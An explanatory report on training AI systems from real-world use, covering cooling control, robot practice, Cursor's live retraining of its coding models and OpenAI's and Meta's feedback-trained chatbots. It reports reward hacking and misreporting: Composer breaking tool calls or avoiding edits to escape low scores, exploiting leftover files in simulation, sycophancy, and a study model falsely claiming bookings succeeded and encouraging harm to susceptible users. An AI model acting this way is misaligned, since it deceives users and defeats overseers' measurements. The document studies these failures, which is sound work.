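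BCOOLER saved less on hot days with heavy demand, when the equipment ran near full capacity and BCOOLER had few options. Some of its savings came from running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. It also learned to compensate for a faulty thermometer on one chiller. The thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply, so BCOOLER set that chiller to 47°F to get water at the permitted maximum of 45°F.

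The trials are good evidence that the whole system beat a well-tuned set of rules, but weaker evidence that it kept improving with experience. Savings at one site rose over time, but Luo and colleagues note that software fixes and cooler autumn weather could also explain this, and they had no time to test the system's parts separately. BCOOLER was close to predictive control, since it searched for the settings with the best short-term forecast. It counts as RL because it tried new settings and learned from the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

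### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Recent robot models mostly learn by imitation. People steer robot arms by remote control, and a model learns to copy the movements. *π∗0.6* (2025), a post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, explains that this method can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but rarely one that succeeds every time. Small errors, such as a missed grasp, compound as they did in Ross's karting experiment.

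Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model that also learns from practice. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, and sends 50 commands a second to the robot's arms. Its first stage of training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The company then improved it on particular tasks with a method called Recap, which repeats three steps:

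1. Robots attempt the task, sometimes with human corrections, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure.
2. A second network, the critic, learns from all the attempts so far to estimate progress.
3. The robot model retrains on the same data, with each action labelled good or bad according to the critic.

The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. The critic's prediction for a successful attempt is therefore the number of steps remaining, with a minus sign. If $V(o_t)$ is its prediction from what the robot observes at step $t$, the advantage of an action is judged over the next 50 steps, about a second of movement:

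$$A_t = V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t) - 50$$

Suppose the critic predicts that 2,000 steps remain. If it predicts 1,900 after 50 more steps, the robot has progressed faster than expected, and the advantage is −1,900 + 2,000 − 50 = +50. If it instead predicts 2,100, the robot has moved further from finishing, and the advantage is −150.

This helps with credit assignment. To make espresso, the robot has to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, and lock it into the machine. If it grips the handle at a bad angle, the basket won't fit later. A critic trained on such failures lowers its estimate at the moment of the bad grip, which correctly attributes the failure to the grip. Unlike the critic in the conference booking, this one can be trained with hundreds of attempts at one task.

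In the third step, the model learns to reproduce both good and bad actions, each with a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot works, the model always gets the "positive" label, so it favours the better actions. The cutoff is usually set so that about 40% of the new practice data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, the share was about 10%. This method can reuse demonstrations and old failures, and it doesn't need groups of attempts or fresh on-policy data. A robot trained on the same data with a version of PPO folded far fewer items per hour.

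The method handles human corrections more simply. An expert watches some of the attempts and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. The method always labels the expert's actions positive, whatever the critic predicts, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that corrections vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and rely on the robot's own practice to improve speed and finer details.

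| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300, without corrections | Success above 90%, 50% more items per hour |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | More than twice as many per hour, about half as many failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | More than twice as many per hour, about half as many failures |
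| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 unaided and 360 with corrections | Twice as many per hour, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 600, without corrections | 97% success |

The T-shirt results are the clearest evidence for trial and error, because the robots improved without any corrections. They did so with only hundreds of attempts, compared with millions for R1-Zero. But each robot model practised one narrow task that it could already partly do, and improvement wasn't always steady. Box assembly slowed down after the first round and sped up only after the second.

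Robots then made espresso for 13 hours, according to the paper, though the company's post gives the times as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours. Other robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory. These runs demonstrate endurance rather than continual learning, because Recap changes the weights only between rounds of practice. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that updating this way lets engineers test each new version on a robot before adopting it.

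Recap still depends heavily on people, who label the attempts, make corrections and reset the scene after each one. The robots also explore very little. They find new approaches only through random variation in their movements or from those corrections. This may not be enough to learn a task they can't yet do at all.

### From separate specialists to one model

Recap produces a separate specialist for each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) reported that a single general model could absorb what the specialists had learned. The model's training data included attempts that π∗0.6 had made during RL, along with demonstrations, failures and videos of people. Each robot attempt had a description that included its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. In use, the model is prompted to make a fast, top-quality attempt with no mistakes.

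Without further training on individual tasks, π0.7 matched the specialists on the espresso, laundry and box tasks, and was faster at varied laundry and boxes. A version trained without the robots' own attempts did worse on all these tasks, so the experience evidently helped. This resembles Patel's forecast that what an agent learns in one job will be added to a base model that everyone uses. But people had to grade the attempts and mark the mistakes before the model could learn from them.

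Kyle Vedder, one of π0.7's many authors, expects most robot RL to take place in simulators built from real-world data. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robots will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then RL. Simulation would remove the need to reset the environment by hand and allow millions of attempts. But a simulator has to reproduce the details that cause failures, such as flattened boxes that stick together so that the robot picks up two at once. *Physical AI* raises a similar concern about learned world models. A policy can exploit their errors to earn high predicted rewards, so they can't replace measurements on real equipment or independent safety systems.

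### What carries over to software agents

A company that wants an assistant to learn from its logs is likely to meet the same problem as the cooling researchers. If the assistant has always booked the cheapest flight, the logs don't show how much users would have liked a direct one. The company could apply Luo and colleagues' check by taking a recorded trip, moving the hotel from five minutes to an hour away from the venue, and seeing whether the model predicts lower satisfaction. If it doesn't, the model hasn't learned that location matters, even if its predictions are accurate on average.

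Hard limits on actions also work for agents that make bookings and payments. Ordinary software can block any payment the user hasn't approved, which is safer than a penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh. Handing back control is harder than in the cooling plant, where the old controller could take over at any moment. A user who has to take over a half-finished booking may not know what the agent has already promised or paid.

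The cooling and robot projects both introduced changes gradually, retrained often, ran checks before deployment and had people who could step in. Gazi and colleagues recommend a similar cycle for systems that interact with people, in which the system learns during use and its developers analyze and redesign it between releases.

Success is easier to measure in these physical tasks than in an assistant's work. A cooling plant's meter records energy use every five minutes, and a person can see whether a robot has made a coffee. Physical sensors can drift, but an assistant has no meter for whether a user is pleased with a trip. The goals were also stable. Using less energy was better throughout the trials, and the standard for a correctly folded shirt doesn't change from day to day, while a traveler's wishes can change during a single booking.

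Each plant also had managers who could agree to the experiment, negotiate the limits and stop the agent. Physical Intelligence has a similar relationship with its customers. Since October 2026, it has let outside developers upload data and adapt its latest models to their own robots, according to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). By contrast, an assistant that asks for a refund affects a store that never agreed to take part in the assistant's training.

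Even the method of comparison would be hard to copy with an AI assistant. Luo and colleagues could alternate controllers every day because the effects of the previous one faded within two hours. An assistant's effects on a user can last longer. For example, a user who missed a flight because of one assistant will treat the next day's assistant differently.

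## Cursor: a coding model retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor trained Composer 2 mainly in sandboxes, but it has also trained models directly on its customers' reactions. It based the rewards on what programmers did after the model acted, such as whether they accepted a suggestion, kept an edit or wrote back to complain. These signals are less direct than the energy meter readings available to the cooling researchers. This is the clearest published case of an agent whose weights change because of what happens while people use it.

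### The Tab model

Cursor began with its Tab model, which is simpler than an agent. It suggests a programmer's next change to the code, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. By September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

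Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to know when to show nothing. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter for this. The filter weighed 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor trained the Tab model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion is worth

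$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15 and one with a 10% chance has −0.15, so the model maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually used also depended on the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same request, which isn't possible with a live user because each request gets only one attempt. Tab can still learn from a single attempt because showing nothing always earns 0, so an accepted suggestion scores above that baseline and a rejected one scores below it. Each user response is a noisy signal, but averaging over a huge number of requests removes much of the noise. Credit assignment is also easy, because the user responds to a single suggestion within seconds.

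The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. If the old rate was 30%, for example, users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70, while the new model made 79 suggestions, of which users accepted about 30 and rejected 49. The training seems mainly to have taught the model to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected.

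Others have copied the idea. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version built on the coding assistant Continue. The system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user was only distracted. *RL in Real Life*, published by the venture capital firm Greylock, names the coding company Cognition as another early user of RL on accepted suggestions.

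### One cycle of about five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, and called it real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Training on real sessions avoids the errors of a simulated user. One cycle works as follows:

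1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to customers through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards. Daily Dose of Data Science gives two examples of the evidence used, which are whether the user kept an edit and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.
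4. The trainer calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
5. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions.
6. If the tests reveal no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

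Real-time RL can only refine a model that is already good. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Composer therefore first learns reasoning and tool use in simulation.

Live training is also slow. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, which would take almost six years at five hours a step. Cursor compensates by making each step very large. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided much of the infrastructure, called real-time RL the "cherry on top" of the main training. Cursor's results fit that description. Between Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, more pretraining and large-scale RL in simulation raised the CursorBench score from 44.2% to 61.3%, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The published gains from training on live users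 range from about 2% to 10%, though on different measures.

### Why the cycle has to be fast

A fast cycle keeps the data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version of the model being trained. Data from an older version can show how to improve that version, but the same change may be wrong for the current one.

Suppose Composer asks a question before acting on 10% of vague requests, and users would be best served if it asked on 30%. Data from this version show that asking works better than guessing, so an update raises the share to 25%. A second update based on the same data pushes just as hard in the same direction and might raise the share to 40%, because the data come from a model that asked too rarely. Fresh data would have shown that asking more often had little benefit left. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason to update quickly, since outdated data increase the risk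 of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. With a five-hour cycle, the data are fully or almost fully on-policy.

In its simulated training, Cursor keeps generating new attempts while the trainer updates the weights, so some of the data are slightly out of date. Dzhulgakov estimates that this lowers the quality of the updates by a few percent, whereas waiting would leave about half the chips idle. In live training, the chips do wait for long periods while users produce the next batch.

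Retraining every few hours leaves less time to notice mistakes. If a fault takes a day to show up in users' projects, Cursor may have trained four more versions by then, all built on the faulty one. Small declines can also accumulate. If tests compared each version only with the previous one and missed a drop of half a percentage point at each update, the drops would total about 17 points in a week.

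### What an A/B test can show

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to an old version or a new one and compares the results. Jackson and colleagues report these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance and the version they use, so with enough data, a difference between them must come from the model. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because users might be working on easier tasks after the model changes.

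How much data is enough depends on the starting rate, which Cursor doesn't give. Assume that users of the old version keep 80% of edits. A relative gain of 2.28% raises this to about 81.8%, a difference $\delta$ of 0.01824. The usual approximation for the number of interactions needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.01824^2} \approx 7{,}500$$

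The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two identical versions would appear to differ 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. If Cursor meant 2.28 percentage points instead of a relative gain, about 4,800 interactions per group would be enough.

The formula treats interactions as independent, but interactions from the same programmer are often similar. If each programmer contributed 20 interactions with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the test would need 2.9 times as many interactions, or about 22,000 per group. A company that collects billions of tokens every few hours can easily gather that many. Detecting the effect of a single update is much harder. If one update produced a tenth of the reported gain, the test would need 100 times the data, or about 750,000 interactions per group before allowing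 for correlation.

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders can't check how precise the three figures are. The first two measures have a larger problem, because they are close to what the training rewards. They show that training changed the numbers it was meant to change, but they are weaker evidence that the code improved. An edit can stay in a project because it is good, because nobody read it closely, or because fixing it would take longer than working around it.

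The share of edits kept can rise while the model produces fewer useful edits. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 80 are easy and users keep 90% of the edits, while 20 are risky and users keep 40%. Users then keep 72 + 8 = 80 edits out of 100. If the model stops attempting half of the risky requests, users keep 72 + 4 = 76 edits out of 90, or 84.4%. The share has risen by more than Cursor's reported gain, but users get four fewer edits they wanted. Waiting time might also fall, because the model would be doing less.

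To rule this out, a test would also have to count completed requests and track the code for weeks, through review and into use. Even then, its results would apply only to the customers who took part, and random assignment can't reveal harms that nobody measures.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to avoid work that might earn a bad score, in one case by making badly formed tool calls. Cursor at first discarded examples that contained such calls, which seemed a reasonable way to clean the data but meant that Composer wasn't penalized for them.

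Suppose Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt is worth

$$0.3 \times (+1) + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$$

A broken call gets the example discarded, which is worth 0. Since 0 is better than −0.4, the policy that earns the most reward breaks the call. The discarded examples never reached the trainer, so the model didn't learn this from them directly. Instead, training on the remaining examples made genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, which raised the probability of everything else, including broken calls.

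More generally, if the chance of success is $p$, an attempt has an expected reward of $2p - 1$. Breaking the call is better than attempting the task whenever $p$ is below 50%, so the model would still work normally on easy tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, the model does better to attempt even a task with a 10% chance of success, since the expected reward is −0.8.

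The second habit was asking clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Composer learned it because part of its reward came from the edits it made. With the same scoring, an edit that users keep 40% of the time is worth −0.2, while a question changes no code and is worth 0. This habit was harder to judge than the first because many such questions are useful. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and a good question can prevent hours of wasted work.

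A sensible reward would make questions less attractive as they became less necessary. With a penalty of 0.3 for each needless question, for example, asking would score higher than editing only when the edit had less than a 35% chance of being kept. Because of a quirk in Cursor's reward, the incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. It hasn't published the new formula.

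A single extra test might not have caught this. One of Cursor's evaluations checks that the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question, and a model that hardly ever edits would do very well on it. The same model would do poorly on CursorBench, where most tasks require changes to code. Cursor needs both kinds of test and a record of how often the model edits in real use.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

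Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time RL because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they also think it is harder to get away with, because people who need working software will object, while a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They compare each attempted hack to a bug report.

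Some cheats depend on simulation. To create practice tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor deleted features from working code and had the model rebuild them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature, the line that defines its inputs. In another case, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. A customer asking for a new feature has no hidden copy of it, so live training wouldn't reward these tricks. Cassano adds that models can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then use tricks that work only in the fake one.

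The two live hacks support the argument less well. Broken commands and needless questions must have annoyed users, but in neither case did the annoyance lower the reward enough. Cursor's engineers noticed the drop in editing through monitoring. Monitoring also exposed Composer 2.5's cheating in simulation, so simulated training doesn't have to rely on the score alone. Jackson and colleagues are right that a higher reward means a better model by definition if the reward truly captures what users want, but both hacks occurred because it didn't.

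Users also have to notice a problem before Cursor collects the data. Suppose the model stops checking how its code handles unusual inputs. Its faster answers raise the share of satisfied users by two percentage points, but an extra 5% of edits contain a hidden bug, and users find only one in ten of these bugs in time to complain. The recorded loss is half a point, so the reward rises by 1.5 points and training reinforces skipping the checks. If users had found every bug in time, the reward would have fallen by three points.

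Such delays may become more common as programmers run several agents in parallel. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as a growing bottleneck in software development. A programmer who checks less of the agent's work gives a less reliable verdict on it. Users can also approve of something that is bad for them, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT in April 2025.

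Cursor's claim is therefore most convincing for failures that users see quickly and its software records. Live users offer little protection during a five-hour cycle against a security flaw that surfaces after three months.

### Longer tasks and single organisations

Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result.

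Less frequent feedback would slow the retraining cycle. If a programmer who now reacts to 20 short answers a day judged two long tasks instead, Cursor would receive a tenth as many rewards from the same customers, and data that now take five hours to collect would take about two days. Cassano expects the cycle to lengthen for this reason, even though Cursor has been trying to shorten it to make training more stable. If Cursor kept the five-hour cycle, a newer version would replace the model working on an eight-hour task before the task ended.

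Long tasks also make credit assignment harder. Composer can handle about 200,000 tokens at once, but it learned in simulation to summarise its work and continue from the summary, so a task can run to millions of tokens. A single final reward covers all the tokens the model produces, including the summaries, so the model learns to write summaries that help it finish.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise correction. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The final reward hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to move toward those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. This works well when an error message shows where the mistake happened.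 It is harder to use when a customer reports the next day that a page loads slowly, because the report doesn't identify which of several hundred steps caused the problem.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for single organisations, whose code may follow unusual conventions. Real sessions are a natural source of training data for these versions, but one organisation provides far fewer of them. An organisation with 50 programmers, each having 20 interactions a day, would take 15 days to produce the total of 15,000 interactions used in the earlier A/B example. Cursor could release about 70 versions of its shared model in that time. A shared model with a small component for each organisation would need less data, and a written style guide in the model's context might be enough for conventions that people can put into words.

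Cursor's later announcements focus on other kinds of training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, many of them from records of how developers work with agents. This is also learning from deployment, but in bulk and without a new version every few hours. The RL for Grok 4.5 took place in constructed environments, and so did the RL for Grok 4.6, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer RL run weighted toward problems that take many hours. None of these announcements mentions real-time RL. Cursor may still use it, but has published no evidence that it works on long tasks.

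Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed the copy for future models. A company that continually trains its models on usage data has to keep test material out of that data, or the check before each release becomes unreliable.

### Consent and ownership

A live coding session can contain trade secrets, passwords and code that belongs to the programmer's employer. A reward alone reveals very little of this. But RL makes successful outputs more likely, and those outputs may include a private name or access key that the model copied from the project. Training a model to reproduce users' code carries a greater risk of leaking this information.

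Programmers can switch off data sharing in Cursor's settings, which protects them but biases the training sample. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to opt out, so the model may learn least about the software in which mistakes do the most harm. Users who share their data have some influence over the model everyone else uses. A group of attackers could repeatedly accept suggestions that install a malicious package, and an update might then make the model more likely to suggest that package to others. Very large batches dilute such an attack, but less so for tasks that few honest users perform.

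User data can change owners after users have agreed to share it. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*). At the end of November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build but kept the agent's harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor had already helped build Grok 4.5, its first model intended for more than software engineering, so sessions recorded in a code editor now help train a general assistant.

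Cursor may need the agreement of other model developers as well as that of its users. Its customers have also used those developers' models, and the consultancy IDC (2026) warned in September that the outputs of those models could be valuable training data for Grok.

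## ChatGPT in April 2025: when user approval becomes the reward

Cursor judges its coding model by what programmers do with the code, such as keeping or undoing an edit. Most chatbot conversations provide no comparable feedback. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a job may act on the answer months later, and OpenAI will rarely learn how it went. The easiest feedback to collect is a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI added those clicks to the reward and released a model that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

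### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It began releasing a new version on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of the people who judge it without giving them better answers.

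By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two explanations of the model's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, published on May 2, describes the training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward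 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Neither account reports a training run without the ratings but otherwise identical, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

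### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, whereas flattery can harm users with ordinary intentions. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

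OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company trusted these results over the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If a model learns to earn approval through flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. Cursor's A/B test had a similar weakness, but programmers run their code and sometimes find that it doesn't work.

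OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes would help OpenAI catch a bad model, but they wouldn't stop training from producing one. To address training, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". An experiment at Meta shows why that is difficult.

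### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a message a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts as a reward. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. People whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings.

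Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a response was to receive one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3) and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines these results with those from Meta's offline tests.

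| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero, so only the gap between two scores is meaningful. If the scores are on the usual scale for reward models, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time, since $1/(1+e^{-0.25}) \approx 0.56$. That loss is modest, but it is an average across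 all answers, while the extra hearts went to 28 messages in 100,000.

The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed only gibberish or "ok". It used "bye" in about 2,080 more messages per 100,000 than the original model did. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of messages with hearts can therefore rise while conversations get shorter, which a company wouldn't normally consider greater satisfaction.

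Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was bad at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward accuracy. It also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users rarely reward them.

Meta's experiment is better evidence about cause than OpenAI's accounts, because the three versions differed only in one weight and Meta assigned users to them at random. The experiment didn't measure whether the model agreed with users' mistakes. But a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, which *Pander Score* (2026) cites, reports that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

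Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from a model's responses. A company that wants to reward long-term satisfaction may therefore have to use an early sign instead, such as a heart. Even a perfect prediction of who will return wouldn't reliably identify satisfied users, because someone may return to a chatbot out of dependence.

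### How training widens the gap

A rating measures how satisfied a user is when they give it, but the user's interests often depend on what happens later. Suppose users show a chatbot a plan to leave a job and open a café. One answer praises the plan, and another warns that it leaves only two months' rent in reserve. The praise gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time and the warning 60%. A year later, users who received the praise rate the advice 2 out of 10 on average, and those who received the warning rate it 8.

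The original model gives each answer half the time. Training rewards thumbs-ups and, as in RLHF, subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty and $p$ is the share of pleasing answers, the policy with the highest score satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\; e^{(0.8-0.6)/\beta}$$

A weaker penalty lets training push the model further toward whatever earns approval.

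| Penalty $\beta$ | Pleasing answers | Thumbs-up rate | Average rating a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 70% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 75% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 78% | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 80% | 2.1 |

Users' opinions of the two answers are the same in every row. Approval rises by ten percentage points while the later rating falls by more than half. An A/B test based on thumbs-ups would favour every step.

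Users often approve of answers that help them, for example when they can immediately check whether a recipe or a spreadsheet formula works. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also approve of some answers that don't help them, so a model trained on approval can gain more of it without becoming more useful.

Companies combine ratings with other rewards, and this gives some protection. Suppose the ratings have a weight of $w$ and a main reward has the remaining $1-w$. If the main reward scores the useful answer 0.3 higher, the pleasing answer wins only if

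$$0.2\,w > 0.3\,(1-w), \quad \text{that is, if } w > 0.6$$

But if both answers are polite and contain no false statements, the main reward might score the useful one only 0.02 higher. A weight of just over 9% on ratings would then reverse the order. Even a small weight can therefore strongly affect tone and emphasis, because other rewards barely distinguish between answers on those qualities. That fits OpenAI's remark about its weakened main reward and the change in tone at Meta.

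Some kinds of feedback are harder to earn by flattery. For example, *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent trained a code-completion model on the code programmers ended up with after correcting its suggestions, and the share of suggestions they accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

### Experiments with susceptible users

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to study what training on ratings could lead to. The experiment started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process.

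In one set of conversations, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In another set, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour when that earned a better rating.

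Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of the simulated users did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour with them, but continued to give the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

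Safeguards only partly worked. In the therapy conversations, harmful behaviour remained common even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let a trained therapist model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

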